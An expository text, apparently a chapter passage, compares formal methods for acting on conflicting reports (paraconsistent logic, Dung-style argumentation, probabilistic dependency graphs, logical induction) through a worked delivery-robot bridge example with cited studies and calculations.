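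Slater was answering the computer scientist Arnon Avron, who had defended Belnap's approach on practical grounds. Removing contradictions from a large database takes time, and people need to use the database in the meantime. If new information arrives constantly, the repairs may never end.

Slater is right that the robot should keep its sources on record. The robot can work out Belnap's values from such a record, but it can't recover the record from the values, because they omit how many sources support each side and how reliable they are. For example, "The bridge is open" has the value B whether the map and the camera disagree or ten good maps disagree with one bad camera. A probability model can take this difference into account if the robot knows how often each source is wrong.

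Avron's reply is strongest when error rates are unknown and there are too many statements to model each source. In the bridge example, conditionalizing alone wasn't enough to decide, because the answer depended on the starting credences, and the value B isn't enough either. Paraconsistent logic lets the robot keep reasoning about everything else, but to decide about the bridge it still needs payoffs and a way to weigh the reports.

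*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) tests a reasoning program similar to Belnap's computer, with a language model as its source of information. The program prompts the model to verify a statement and, separately, to refute it. On two sets of factual questions, this raised a standard accuracy score by about six percentage points compared with asking for a single verdict. But the program gave no answer when the model's replies were contradictory or uncertain, and skipping difficult questions tends to raise accuracy by itself.

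Allen and colleagues also applied the program to a medication-safety database with 228 original statements and 712 derived from them. It found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as the conclusion that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions did not affect the rest of the database, which remained usable while someone corrected the errors. This is the situation Avron had in mind.

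## Deciding by arguments and counterarguments

A robot with conflicting reports can also base an argument on each report and accept only the arguments it can defend. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) builds on an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", to set out the standard theory of which arguments a rational agent may accept.

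Dung illustrates the saying with negotiators from two countries at war. The first says they can't negotiate because the second's government doesn't recognize the first's. The second makes the same complaint, so neither has won. The first then says the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognizing it. If the second has no answer, the first has won.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

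An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. The theory uses only the attacks, not the content of the arguments. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no larger admissible set contains it. There may be several, and each is a position that an agent could hold against every objection in the framework. The grounded extension is more cautious, and there is always exactly one. An agent can compute it in three steps:

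1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

In symbols, if F(E) is the set of arguments that E defends, the agent starts with the empty set and computes

$$E_0=\varnothing,\qquad E_{k+1}=F(E_k)$$

until the set stops changing.

In the bridge example, let M be the argument "the map shows the bridge as open, so it is open", and C the argument "the camera shows a barrier, so it is closed". M and C attack each other. Neither is free from attack, so the procedure stops immediately and the robot accepts neither argument.

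A new argument S, "the camera failed its self-test, so its images are unreliable", attacks C. Nothing attacks S, so the robot accepts it. S defends M by attacking C, M's only attacker, so the robot accepts M too. Another argument T, "the self-test has a known bug, so its result means nothing", then attacks S. The robot accepts T and must drop S. It no longer has an accepted argument against C, so it also drops M.

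| Arguments | Accepted first | Added next | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, C | none | none | empty | {M}, {C} |
| M, C, S | S | M | {S, M} | {S, M} |
| M, C, S, T | T | none | {T} | {T, M}, {T, C} |

The grounded extension satisfies static consistency in that no accepted argument attacks another. It also satisfies a form of support consistency, since the robot accepts M only while it has an accepted answer to C. Doyle's truth maintenance system achieves something similar with its out-lists. Dung showed that most major approaches to non-monotonic reasoning are special forms of argumentation. His theory also handles paradoxical loops better. An argument that attacks itself, like the one about the technician who comes only if no technician is coming, never belongs to an admissible set, and the agent can still evaluate the other arguments.

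### From accepted arguments to a decision

An agent that has to act also needs arguments for its options. Leila Amgoud's *A unified setting for inference and decision* (2012) describes a two-stage procedure in which the agent first works out which conclusions about the facts are justified, then compares its options by the strength of the arguments for and against them.

*Revising option status in argument-based decision systems* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2012) studies a version with arguments for options but none against them. An argument about the facts can attack an argument for an option by undermining a belief it relies on, but not the reverse. This rules out the wishful thinking that was a danger when goals determined the beliefs. Arguments for different options attack each other, but an attack fails if its target is at least as strong as the attacker. Strength depends on how certain the information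 is and how important the benefit is.

Each option then has one of four statuses, from best to worst:

- **Acceptable:** at least one argument for it is in every extension.
- **Negotiable:** no argument for it is in every extension, but at least one is in some extension.
- **Non-supported:** there are no arguments for it.
- **Rejected:** there are arguments for it, but none is in any extension.

Suppose the robot has two arguments. One is for crossing, because the bridge is open and crossing earns 10. The other is for the detour, because it earns 4 whether or not the bridge is open. C attacks the argument for crossing. If the robot ranks the argument for crossing as stronger than the one for the detour, then after the failed self-test, crossing is acceptable and the detour is rejected. Before the self-test, and again after the robot learns of the bug, both options are negotiable under preferred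 extensions and rejected under the grounded extension.

That is a poor result, because the detour works whether or not the bridge is open. The argument for crossing isn't accepted, but it still blocks the argument for the detour. If the robot instead ranks the argument for the detour higher because it is more certain, it takes the detour even when it has accepted that the bridge is open. The ranking therefore has to change with the evidence.

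Amgoud and Prade (2004), in *Using Arguments for Making Decisions*, build arguments from uncertain information and goals ranked by priority. When the information and the goals are consistent, their method makes the same decisions as rules from possibility theory, including a pessimistic rule like the one Giang and Shenoy criticized. The advantages of argumentation are that it can handle inconsistent information and lets people see the reasons for a choice, which are hard to find in a formula.

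More arguments don't always make a decision easier. In an example from Amgoud and Vesic, one option is acceptable and the other is rejected. The agent then learns a new argument for the rejected option but can't compare its strength with that of the existing arguments. Under the grounded extension, both options are now rejected. The robot would be in this position if it had decided to cross and then learned that the detour passes another customer's house, but couldn't weigh that against the time saved.

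### A diagnostic assistant for gynecologists

*Gynaecological Artificial Intelligence Diagnostics (GAID) GAID and Its Performance as a Tool* (Tanos, Yiangou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an argument-based program that suggests diagnoses from a list of 137 diseases. The program's knowledge is in tables that doctors can read. Each row describes a set of symptoms and findings and marks the diseases that fit. Lower rows add detail, and their arguments are stronger than those from the rows above.

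For example, vaginal discharge alone supports several diagnoses, including candidiasis, chlamydia and gonorrhea. If the discharge is also profuse, thin and green, the arguments for candidiasis and chlamydia become weaker than those for gonorrhea, trichomoniasis and bacterial vaginosis. If it is also frothy, only trichomoniasis and bacterial vaginosis remain plausible. GAID lists all the plausible diseases with the reasons for each, and leaves the choice to the doctor.

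The researchers ran GAID on the records of 50 patients and compared its lists with one specialist's at three stages of the consultation. If the specialist suspected e diseases, GAID listed s, and c were on both lists, the score was

$$\frac{c}{e}\cdot\frac{137-|s-e|}{137}$$

The average rose from 0.563 for first suspicions to 0.685 for the initial diagnosis and 0.873 for the final one. In two cases GAID differed greatly from the specialist, who explained why. The developers corrected only the relevant tables, which raised the final average from 0.853 to 0.873.

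The correction is a good example of local revision, but the higher score comes from the same patients whose cases had exposed the errors. The score is also lenient, because GAID still gets 128/137, or about 0.93, if it lists ten diseases and the specialist suspects only one of them. GAID could therefore score highly by usually including what the specialist suspected, without being able to pick out the right disease. The study also did not compare these results with those of a probabilistic program or of doctors who used GAID during consultations.

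### Kakas's dialectic rationality

Antonis Kakas, a computer scientist and coauthor of the GAID study, thinks machines should reason this way in general. *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI* (Kakas, 2025) proposes a standard called dialectic rationality. A conclusion meets this standard if it is "reasonably justified", meaning the agent can build a coherent case for it from clear facts and assumptions and defend that case against counterarguments. The conclusion need not be certain or better than every alternative.

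Kakas's example is a light in a building without electricity. The light is off at dawn, and someone turns on the switch at mid-morning. There are three arguments about whether the light is then on:

- It was off before, so it is still off.
- Turning on a switch turns on the light.
- The switch has no effect without electricity.

The argument about the switch is stronger than the one from the past, and the argument about electricity is stronger still, so the light is off. But suppose the electricity came back sometime in the morning, and nobody knows whether that was before or after someone turned on the switch. The arguments for "on" and "off" are then equally good. Kakas thinks the agent should accept that it faces a dilemma and explain both sides.

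Kakas defends this standard mainly by arguing that real problems involve many criteria. Aristotle held that ethics requires a balance among several considerations, and that judges must sometimes correct a written law because lawmakers couldn't foresee every case. An AI system likewise has to be effective, understandable and ethical. Kakas argues that a solution to such a problem is optimal only because somebody selected a few criteria and neglected the rest. It would be better to look for solutions that are good enough on every criterion and improve them with experience.

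A utility function can include any number of criteria, but this is a good defence of expected utility only when somebody can specify the trade-offs between them. An agent may have no settled view of how much one goal is worth relative to another.

Kakas also calls reasoning by maximum probability "brittle", because a tiny difference between two numbers can force a conclusion. This criticism is fair for a rule about what to believe, but weaker for expected utility. In the bridge example, the detour is worth 4, while crossing is worth 3.8 at p = 0.69 and 4.2 at p = 0.71. The robot therefore switches from the detour to crossing between these two values of p, but a small error in p loses little expected utility.

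The proposal is most persuasive where people need to challenge a machine's decision. The reasons for a conclusion are also its explanation, so someone who disagrees can attack a particular step. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a system in which a language model generates arguments for and against a claim. Users can change the arguments, and the system then revises its assessment. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues (2026) expect language models to remove an old obstacle, the need to prepare the information for each subject by hand.

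### Several answers or none

The cautious version of argumentation often gives no answer, and the bolder version can give too many. If the map and the camera disagree about each of the 20 bridges on a route, the grounded (cautious) extension is empty and there are more than a million preferred (bolder) extensions, each a defensible view of which bridges are open.

Kakas replies that this reflects a real lack of information, and that an agent shouldn't pretend to have a single answer. That works for GAID, because a doctor makes the decision and can order more tests. But it doesn't settle what a robot at a junction should do, because "reasonably justified" permits both crossing and the detour, much as E-admissibility does with a credal set.

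Another reply is to rank the arguments. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, ranked them by credibility for a language model that checks facts against web pages. When two passages contradict each other, only the more credible one attacks the other. Attacks then never form a loop, so there is exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded one. One question was whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article below it attributed the tear to vomiting. The article scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the method accepted the article, and the language model changed its answer from "yes" to the correct "no".

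This solution is also brittle. If the map's credibility is 0.61 and the camera's is 0.60, the robot accepts the map's report and rejects the camera's entirely. If the two are equally credible, neither report attacks the other, and the robot accepts both "open" and "closed". Amgoud and Vesic's rule for attacks has the same consequence for equally strong arguments about the facts.

The results were also mixed. On a set of questions with conflicting sources, the language model answered 80.3 percent correctly with both the credibility scores and the list of accepted passages, 78.2 percent with neither, and 76.7 percent with the list alone. On two other sets, the full method slightly reduced accuracy unless Han and colleagues used it only for questions where it had rejected at least one passage.

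### Adding weights and probabilities

Like Belnap's four values, Dung's theory does not represent how strong the evidence is on each side. It also does not account for how much is at stake, unless somebody adds an argument about the danger or changes the ranking.

Weighted frameworks give each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, and allow arguments to support each other as well as attack. In one common method, called DF-QuAD, the agent compares an argument's supporters, with strengths s, and its attackers, with strengths t:

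$$g=\prod_{\text{attackers}}(1-t)-\prod_{\text{supporters}}(1-s)$$

An empty product counts as 1. If β is the starting strength, the final strength is β + (1 − β)g when g is positive and β + βg when g is negative.

Let "the bridge is open" start at 0.5, with support of 0.9 from the map and an attack of 0.8 from the camera. Then g is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the final strength is 0.55. Suppose the failed self-test has strength 1, and the report of a bug in the test has strength 0.5:

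| Arguments | Strength of the self-test | Strength of the camera | Strength of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and camera | – | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| With the failed self-test | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| With the report of a bug | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The robot's confidence now changes by degrees, but the strengths aren't probabilities. With one argument on each side and a starting strength of 0.5, the formula averages the two reports, as the Paraconsistent Decision Method does. If nine more maps also show the bridge as open, the strength rises only to 0.6, because the camera's attack limits it. Ten maps with independent errors would make a Bayesian robot almost certain that the bridge is open. Comparing these strengths with the 0.7 threshold for crossing would therefore be a mistake.

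Han and colleagues tested a weighted method on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as which side won. It was right 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.0 percent for a model that scored the answers directly and about 65 percent for an earlier argument-based method. The weighted method used the direct model's score as its starting strength, and its accuracy fell to 74.8 percent when it used a neutral 0.5 instead. When the direct model was already at least 80 percent confident, adding arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. So the arguments helped mainly in uncertain cases, and the result depended on the starting strength, just as the robot's original decision depended on its starting credences.

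Probabilistic versions keep Dung's theory but treat it as uncertain which arguments are sound. Suppose the map's argument is sound with probability 0.9 and the camera's with probability 0.8, independently, and the robot computes the grounded extension for each combination:

| Sound arguments | Probability | Accepted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 0.18 | open |
| Camera only | 0.08 | closed |
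| Both | 0.72 | none |
| Neither | 0.02 | none |

This preserves the information that the evidence is mostly in conflict. To decide, the robot must still choose how to treat the 0.74 that supports neither conclusion. If it ignores that part, the probability that the bridge is open is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, the same as conditionalizing on both reports from even odds. The detour is again slightly better, and it would be far better if a closed bridge meant falling into the river.

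Kakas makes an exception for such cases, giving safety priority over the other criteria in safety-critical systems. But almost every delivery involves some risk, so a robot that always put safety first would make almost no deliveries. Somebody has to decide which risks are large enough for the exception to apply, and that requires rough estimates of probabilities and losses, just as choosing Pareschi's threshold τ does.

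## Probabilistic dependency graphs: measuring inconsistency and acting to reduce it

A robot with two conflicting reports can also keep both as probabilities, calculate how badly they conflict, and look for changes that reduce the conflict. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2020) introduced a type of model for this purpose. Later work used the model to develop a general procedure for learning, drawing inferences and choosing actions.

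### Graphs that can hold a conflict

A probabilistic dependency graph has a node for each variable, such as whether the bridge is open, and an arrow for each probability statement. Some arrows give a plain probability, like the map's 0.9. Others run from one variable to another and give conditional probabilities, such as how likely heavy traffic is if the bridge is open and if it is closed. Each arrow has a weight, β, that represents how confident the modeler is that the statement is reliable.

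The more familiar Bayesian network allows only one table of probabilities per variable, so it always represents a single consistent probability function. Richardson and Halpern show the drawback with a traveler called Grok, who thinks that guns are illegal in a neighboring district with probability 0.95 and that "floomps" are illegal with probability 0.1. Grok then learns that "floomp" is another word for gun with probability 0.92. No probability function fits all three statements, since the last two make guns illegal with probability only about 0.16. Grok would have to change or discard something immediately in a Bayesian network, but can add an arrow to a dependency graph, notice the conflict, and look up the law before deciding what to give up.

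Adding an arrow is also reversible, unlike conditionalization. When the technician reports that the camera is faulty, the robot deletes the camera's arrow and still has the map's 0.9.

Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, defends this tolerance of conflict against the old saying that a man with two watches is never sure of the time. Two watches that agree are better evidence of the time than one, but only because they could have disagreed.

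### Inconsistency as a number

The measure of conflict uses relative entropy, which compares two probability functions μ and p over the same possibilities:

$$D(\mu\,\|\,p)=\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}$$

D is zero if μ and p are identical and positive otherwise. In data compression, an efficient code gives common messages short codewords. If someone designs such a code for messages that follow p, but the messages actually follow μ, then D is the average extra length per message.

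The inconsistency of a graph is the smallest weighted sum of relative entropies that any single probability function can achieve:

$$\min_\mu \sum_L \beta_L\, D(\mu\,\|\,p_L)$$

Here L runs over the arrows. For a conditional statement, D is an average over the values of the variable it depends on. If one probability function fits every statement, the inconsistency is zero.

In the bridge example, suppose the map and the camera both have weight 1. The best compromise is a probability of 0.6 that the bridge is open. Its relative entropy is about 0.31 from the map's report and 0.38 from the camera's, which sum to 0.69. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a formula for any two statements p and q with weights r and s:

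$$-(r+s)\ln\sum_x \left(p(x)^r\,q(x)^s\right)^{1/(r+s)}$$

With equal weights, the term for "open" is the square root of 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.424, and the term for "closed" is the square root of 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.283. They sum to 1/√2, or about 0.707, so the inconsistency is −2 ln(1/√2) = ln 2. The compromise probability of "open" is the first term's share of the sum, 0.6. Crossing is then worth 2 and the detour 4, so the robot takes the detour.

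Other weights give other decisions:

| Map's weight | Camera's weight | Compromise | Inconsistency | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 8.0 |

The robot crosses once the map's weight is more than about 1.65 times the camera's. Only the ratio of the weights affects the compromise, but doubling both weights doubles the inconsistency, so an inconsistency figure such as 0.69 means little unless we know the weights. Its closeness to the contradiction figure of 0.7 from the Paraconsistent Decision Method is a coincidence. Unlike that method, probabilistic dependency graphs also cover conflicts that involve several linked statements, like Grok's.

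The weights come from outside the graph, and here they settle the decision. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) distinguishes this kind of confidence, which is trust in a report, from the probability that the report is true. In one of its examples, an agent that learns φ with confidence α moves only part of the way to the conditionalized probability:

$$(1-\alpha)P+\alpha P(\cdot\mid\varphi)$$

If the robot's credence that the bridge is open is 0.9 and it receives a report with confidence 0.5 that the bridge is closed, its credence falls to 0.45. A robot could estimate this confidence from each source's past errors, but with good error records it could often conditionalize instead.

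The compromise also treats reports as opinions to be averaged rather than as separate pieces of evidence. When two sources both give a probability of 0.7, Richardson and Halpern's graph gives 0.7, while an older type of model that multiplies the two gives about 0.85. The answer of 0.7 is better if one source copied the other. But if two maps both give 0.9, each starting from even odds and making independent errors, conditionalization gives about 0.99. The graph's answer stays at 0.9 however many maps agree. Extra maps do count for more against the camera, and ten of them raise the compromise to 0.87.

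Probability zero remains a problem. If the robot gives a camera fault probability zero and then accepts the technician's report as certain, every probability function has an infinite score, so there is no best compromise. The robot can recover by deleting the statement that ruled out a fault, but it can't use the measure to decide which of the two statements to delete.

### Repairing a graph piece by piece

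Calculating a graph's inconsistency is NP-hard in general. Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023), in *Inference for probabilistic dependency graphs*, found an efficient method for graphs that are close enough in structure to a tree. For general graphs, Richardson and colleagues proved that even approximating the inconsistency closely enough is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula.

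Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, therefore propose working on a small part of the graph at a time. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose which statements to attend to, and how much weight to give each.
2. Choose which statements may change, and how freely.
3. Calculate the inconsistency of the statements under attention.
4. Adjust the changeable statements in the direction that reduces it fastest.

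The second step lets an agent protect direct observations and basic principles from revision. In the bridge example, the result depends on what the robot may change. If it may change only the camera's figure, that figure moves from 0.2 to 0.9 and the inconsistency disappears. If it may change only the map's figure, that figure moves from 0.9 to 0.2 and the inconsistency also disappears. If it may change only its own estimate, the estimate moves to 0.6 and an inconsistency of ln 2 remains. The third result seems right before the technician calls, because the robot has no reason yet to change either report.

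Samiei and colleagues show that many methods in machine learning fit this pattern. Suppose an image classifier's output conflicts with a picture's label. Changing the classifier to remove the conflict is ordinary training, and changing the label is prediction. Changing the picture produces an adversarial example, an image altered to make the classifier give a chosen answer.

They tested the algorithm on four artificial graphs with 4 to 7 variables and 3 to 6 arrows. The probabilities were random, and the initial inconsistency ranged from 0.15 to 0.21. Three strategies for directing attention each ran for 20 rounds:

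| Attention in each round | Average reduction in inconsistency | Average change in the best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| All arrows | 99.23% | 0.39 |
| A random half of the arrows | 72.19% | 0.26 |
| All arrows touching one random variable | 99.37% | 0.32 |

The last column shows the largest change in the probability of any event. Focusing on one variable at a time worked about as well as attending to everything, and it changed the compromise less on average. However, Samiei and colleagues say it caused the most change on the larger graphs.

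These results show that local repairs can remove conflict from small graphs, but not that the repaired beliefs are more accurate, because the probabilities were random and there were no true values to compare them with. As Samiei and colleagues point out, an agent could remove every conflict by making all its beliefs uniform. The robot would then set both reports to 0.5 and lose all its information about the bridge.

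A repair can also create or worsen a conflict outside the part of the graph the robot is attending to. For example, the robot might raise its estimated probability that the bridge is open to match the map, while another part of the graph contains a long queue of cars and a rule that queues form when the bridge is closed. This removes the conflict with the map but worsens the one with the queue, and the robot won't notice until it attends to the queue. Samiei and colleagues leave unresolved the question of when the algorithm settles on a final answer.

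### From inconsistency to action

To model a decision, Samiei and colleagues combine in one graph the agent's belief about the state of the world, its possible actions, their outcomes and the utility of each outcome. Nothing in that graph makes a high utility better than a low one, so they add an optimistic constraint. It assigns probability k·eᵘ to an event already set as certain in the graph, where u is the outcome's utility and the constant k keeps the probability from exceeding 1. A bad outcome makes this probability low, which conflicts with the event being certain. The agent calculates the graph's inconsistency for each action and picks the action that gives the lowest.

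Their Proposition 7 covers two extreme cases. In the first, the agent has infinite confidence in its belief about the world and finite confidence in the constraint. The belief can't shift, so the only conflict that depends on the action comes from the constraint. With weight β on the constraint, the inconsistency is

$$\beta\,E[-\ln(k e^{u})]=-\beta\,(E[u]+\ln k)$$

The action with the lowest inconsistency is therefore the one with the highest expected utility. If p is 0.6, k is e⁻¹⁰ and β is 1, crossing has an inconsistency of 8 and the detour 6, so the robot takes the detour.

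This encodes expected utility but gives no new reason to maximize it. The rule follows because the logarithm in relative entropy cancels the exponential in the constraint, and a different constraint would have produced a different rule. In the thesis, Richardson concedes that representing preferences this way involves "questionable probabilistic beliefs".

In the second case, the constraint has infinite weight and the belief has finite weight. The agent then picks the action that could lead to the best possible outcome. The robot crosses unless it is certain the bridge is closed, even if trying to cross a closed bridge would put it in the river.

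The proof also contains a formula for the cases in between. If t is the constraint's weight divided by the belief's, choosing the lowest inconsistency amounts to choosing the action with the highest value of

$$\frac1t\ln\sum_s p(s)\,e^{t\,u(s,a)}$$

where u(s,a) is the payoff of action a in state s. For p = 0.6, this gives:

| t | Crossing | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.0 | 4 | Detour |
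| 0.04 | 3.8 | 4 | Detour |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 4 | Cross |
| 1 | 9.5 | 4 | Cross |
| Very large | 10.0 | 4 | Cross |

The robot starts to cross when t reaches about 0.046. If the two weights are equal, it crosses whenever p is above about 0.0025, whether a closed bridge means a loss of 10 or 100. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying t by ten, so changing the units can change the decision, which doesn't happen with expected utility.

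The optimism occurs because the minimization can shift the agent's probabilities toward states that suit the action it is considering. At t = 0.1, when the robot considers crossing, the probability of "open" rises from 0.6 to 0.92. Infinite confidence in the belief prevents this shift, but the robot can't have infinite confidence in both the map's 0.9 and the camera's 0.2, because the inconsistency would be infinite for every action. It has to compute the compromise of 0.6 first and hold it fixed while choosing an action.

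The same optimism makes it hard to derive cautious rules, such as the worst-case rule for credal sets, because here the probabilities move in the agent's favor. Samiei and colleagues suspect that their algorithm could reproduce worst-case rules by alternating between two sets of choices about attention and control, as in a two-player game, but they leave this to future work.

### Changing the action, the preferences or the beliefs

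Suppose the robot intends to cross the bridge, believes it is open with probability 0.6, and wants to avoid a closed bridge. Samiei and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this kind of conflict. The robot can change its action and take the detour, which is the usual rational response. It can change its preferences so that it no longer minds finding the bridge closed. Or it can change its beliefs through wishful thinking and become almost certain that the bridge is open.

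Their objection to wishful thinking is that it may lead to more inconsistency later. Richardson's 2022 paper proved a result that can be used to calculate how much. The inconsistency between a belief and an observation made with certainty is −ln q, where q is the probability that the belief gave to the observation. If the robot keeps its credence that the bridge is open at 0.6 and finds the bridge closed, the inconsistency is 0.92. If it has raised its credence to 0.999, the inconsistency is 6.9. If 0.6 is the correct probability, the inconsistency averaged over both possible observations is 0.67 for a robot that keeps its credence at 0.6 and about 2.8 for one that raises it to 0.999.

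This argument works only if the robot will look at the bridge and takes that into account beforehand. Richardson also proved that adding a statement to a graph, or increasing a weight, never reduces the inconsistency. An agent that cared only about keeping its inconsistency low would therefore have no reason to make observations, and would do best with no beliefs. Letting the robot adjust only its action prevents wishful thinking, but somebody must also stop the robot from ignoring unwelcome evidence.

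Richardson suggests at the end of the thesis that it might be safer to build AI systems that pursue consistent beliefs than to give them utility functions, because people can test beliefs against reality. Samiei and colleagues hope for systems whose behavior comes from explicit beliefs that people can inspect and adjust. That would help when something goes wrong. But by their Proposition 7, an agent that minimizes inconsistency can be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer or a reckless optimist, depending on two weights. People would have to check those weights, and the limits on what the agent may change or ignore, as carefully as they would check a utility function.

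## Deciding before the consequences of one's beliefs are worked out

Working out what a set of beliefs implies takes time, and an agent often has to act before it has finished. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that real people change their credences by thinking, without new data. Conditionalization can't describe such a change, because it assumes logical omniscience.

Suppose the bridge's operator uses the digits of pi as a substitute for random numbers, and closes the bridge today if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The robot knows this rule but hasn't calculated the digit. A credence of 0.1 that the bridge is closed seems sensible, and it makes crossing worth 8. But the digit is a matter of pure mathematics, so the classical standard allows only a credence of 0 or 1.

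Calculating the digit first, like inspecting the bridge with the drone, would let the robot cross only when the bridge is open. That is worth 9.4 before deducting anything for the calculation, so the robot should calculate the digit if the deduction is less than 1.4. This comparison makes sense only if the robot can be uncertain about arithmetic.

Hacking's remedy was to replace the logically possible states with personal possibilities, the states the agent hasn't yet ruled out. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) builds on Hacking's work to develop a version of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance and includes rules for updating on logical facts. With personal possibilities, the robot can start with ten values for the digit, although nine are mathematically impossible. When it finishes the calculation, it deletes those nine and conditionalizes as it would after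 an observation. Likewise, until the robot combines the two log entries about faulty cameras, it can keep a state in which both entries are true and the camera works.

This explains how thinking changes credences, but not what they should be beforehand. A robot that started with a credence of 0.5 that the digit is a 7 would satisfy the same rules.

### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for credences about unproved statements. It starts from the Dutch book argument, which is too demanding for an agent with limited time because a bookie who knows a single logical fact that the agent doesn't can guarantee a profit. The paper therefore requires only that no efficient program can keep making money from the agent.

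"Logical Induction" describes an imagined market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in a sentence on day n is the price at which the agent will buy or sell that share. A theorem prover publishes more theorems every day. A trader is a program that places orders based on the prices so far, and its running time on day n may grow at most polynomially in n.

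Many sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Call an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. If T is the trader's order on each day, including the cash it pays or receives, the trader's possible net worths are

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

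where W(…) is the value of the holdings under assignment W. The trader exploits the market if these numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that it can gain without limit while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter statement of this criterion and presents it as a partial solution.

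For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses stop growing once the theorem prover publishes the sentence, and after that it gains 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "the map is out of date" costs 20 cents, "the camera is faulty" costs 30 cents, and the theorem prover has proved that at least one is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. If the prices never changed, a trader could repeat this purchase every day. Each trader can therefore correct one kind of mistake without understanding the rest of the market.

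### How to construct a logical inductor

Traders' orders must depend continuously on prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. If their orders change gradually, there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell.

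Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm sets each day's prices as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, giving trader k with budget b a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
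4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. The proof uses an adjustment that raises the price of every share the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying sets of prices one after another.

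The large trader's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of that trader's copies would too. The large trader owns a fixed fraction of that copy, and the other copies it holds can lose at most $2 in total, so the large trader's gains would also be unlimited. Since its gains can't exceed $1, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

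### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, including these:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence settles toward a limit. |
| Coherence | The limits obey the probability laws, and every theorem has a limit of 1. |
| Timely learning | If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. |
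| Statistical patterns | If a fraction q of a series is true and no efficient method can predict which sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches q. |
| Calibration | About 80 percent of the sentences priced near 0.8 are true, if that percentage settles down. |
| Trust in later beliefs | Today's price approaches today's estimate of the price on a later day. |

Timely learning means that a logical inductor can come to trust a pattern before it can prove each case. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Proving it for the nth input may require running the program for centuries. Even so, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2 approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after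 checking enough of them.

The statistical property explains why it is sensible to assign a probability of 0.1 to a remote digit of pi being a 7, provided no efficient method can predict such digits. But the property applies to an endless series of ever more remote digits, not to the 87,653rd digit in particular.

Coherence holds only in the limit, so the prices on any given day may still violate the laws of probability. The properties about day n hold only approximately, with errors that shrink toward zero at an unspecified rate. Changing all the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the agent satisfies the logical induction criterion, so a robot could make its first million decisions with absurd credences and still be a logical inductor.

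No computable formula gives, for every provable sentence, the time its price takes to come within a given distance of 1. Such a formula would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for theories that can describe computer programs. This limit applies to every logical inductor, not just the slow algorithm above.

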